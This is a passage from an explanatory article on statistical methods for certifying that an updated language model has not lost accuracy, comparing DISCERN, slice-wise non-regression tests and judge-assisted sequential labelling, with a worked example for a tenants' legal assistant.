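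With a tolerance of one point, 56% of harmless updates passed without human work. Those with too much churn to pass this way needed a median of 327 judgements, against 2,906 for a method that judged answers whether or not they had changed. DISCERN raised an alarm 98.6% of the time when accuracy had dropped by two points or more. Balachandran tested mostly small classifiers, along with language models of up to 1.4 billion weights that sorted text into categories. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers that a judge has to score.

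DISCERN also requires that the decision to check an answer not depend on whether the answer was wrong. For the tenants' firm, this means a tenant's complaint can prompt a test but can't be the reason that answer is in the sample. Otherwise the sample would contain too many mistakes.

In the deposits example, an average drop of zero would have satisfied DISCERN even though the other subjects got worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) test each subject separately in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. The firm names the subjects and the largest acceptable drop in advance, and it keeps the old version if any subject does not pass.

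A common mistake is to release an update because no test found a significant drop. Small tests rarely find one. In a simulation with 32 subjects and 512 questions on each, one subject was just beyond its limit. The rule "release unless harm is evident" let the update through 99.7% of the time. A rule that required evidence of safety on every subject let it through 2.6% of the time.

The stricter rule takes a lot of questions. A general formula in the paper gives a number that is sufficient for each subject:

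questions = (2 / m²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

Here m is the gap between the true change and the permitted drop, K is the number of subjects, α is the chance of passing a bad update and β is the chance of rejecting a good one. For five subjects, a permitted drop of five points, an update that changes nothing on average, α = 5% and β = 20%, the formula gives about 9,900 questions per subject. Exact tests need fewer, but still many. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on models that read handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time, including when the new one was better on average.

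The third method, from *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026), sorts updates into better, worse and unchanged within a tolerance. An automated judge scores every answer, and people check answers one at a time until the evidence is conclusive. The judge's scores help decide which answers people check, but the method makes sure that these include some the judge is confident about. In simulations, checking mainly the answers the judge was unsure about required more human checks as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because that rule almost never tested the confident verdicts, where a single mistake would matter most.

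| Method | What it certifies | What people must judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Qadir's leakage test | Few answers changed outside the declared area | Nothing | Whether any answer is true |
| DISCERN | Average accuracy has not dropped beyond a tolerance | Some of the answers that changed, or none | Losses on one subject that gains on another offset |
| Slice-wise tests | No named subject has dropped beyond its tolerance | Answers on every named subject | Losses on a subject nobody named |
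| Zhou and colleagues' method | Average accuracy is better, worse or about the same | Answers chosen with the judge's help | Losses on one subject that gains on another offset |

### A short check for the tenants' assistant

The four methods measure the change since the last test, so none of them directly supports the certificate's claim that at most 2% of the current product's answers are false. To test that claim, the certifier can ask the new version the roughly 525 questions from the original test. As in the comparison of a fine-tuned model with its base, the lawyers read only the answers that changed in substance, and the rest keep their verdicts. The certifier then has a verdict on every answer, and the new version passes if no more than five are false.

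The saving depends on how many answers change. If the assistant behaves like the chat models that Usama and Qadir tested, the lawyers would have to review 60 to 112 answers because of noise alone, which would take 15 to 28 hours at 15 minutes each. After ordinary fine-tuning, they would have to review 212 to 269 answers, which would take 53 to 67 hours, compared with 131 hours for a full test. Repeatable arithmetic on the server would remove much of the noise. The program that decides whether two answers have the same substance also needs checking, since Usama and Qadir didn't compare theirs with human judgement.

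The saved questions also become less reliable with reuse. If the old version passed because the certifier happened to draw easy questions, a similar new version will pass for the same reason. A firm that tries many versions against the same questions will eventually find one that passes by luck. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a developer who tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data and released any that passed would have released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. The certifier should keep the questions secret, limit the number of attempts and replace part of the set at each renewal.
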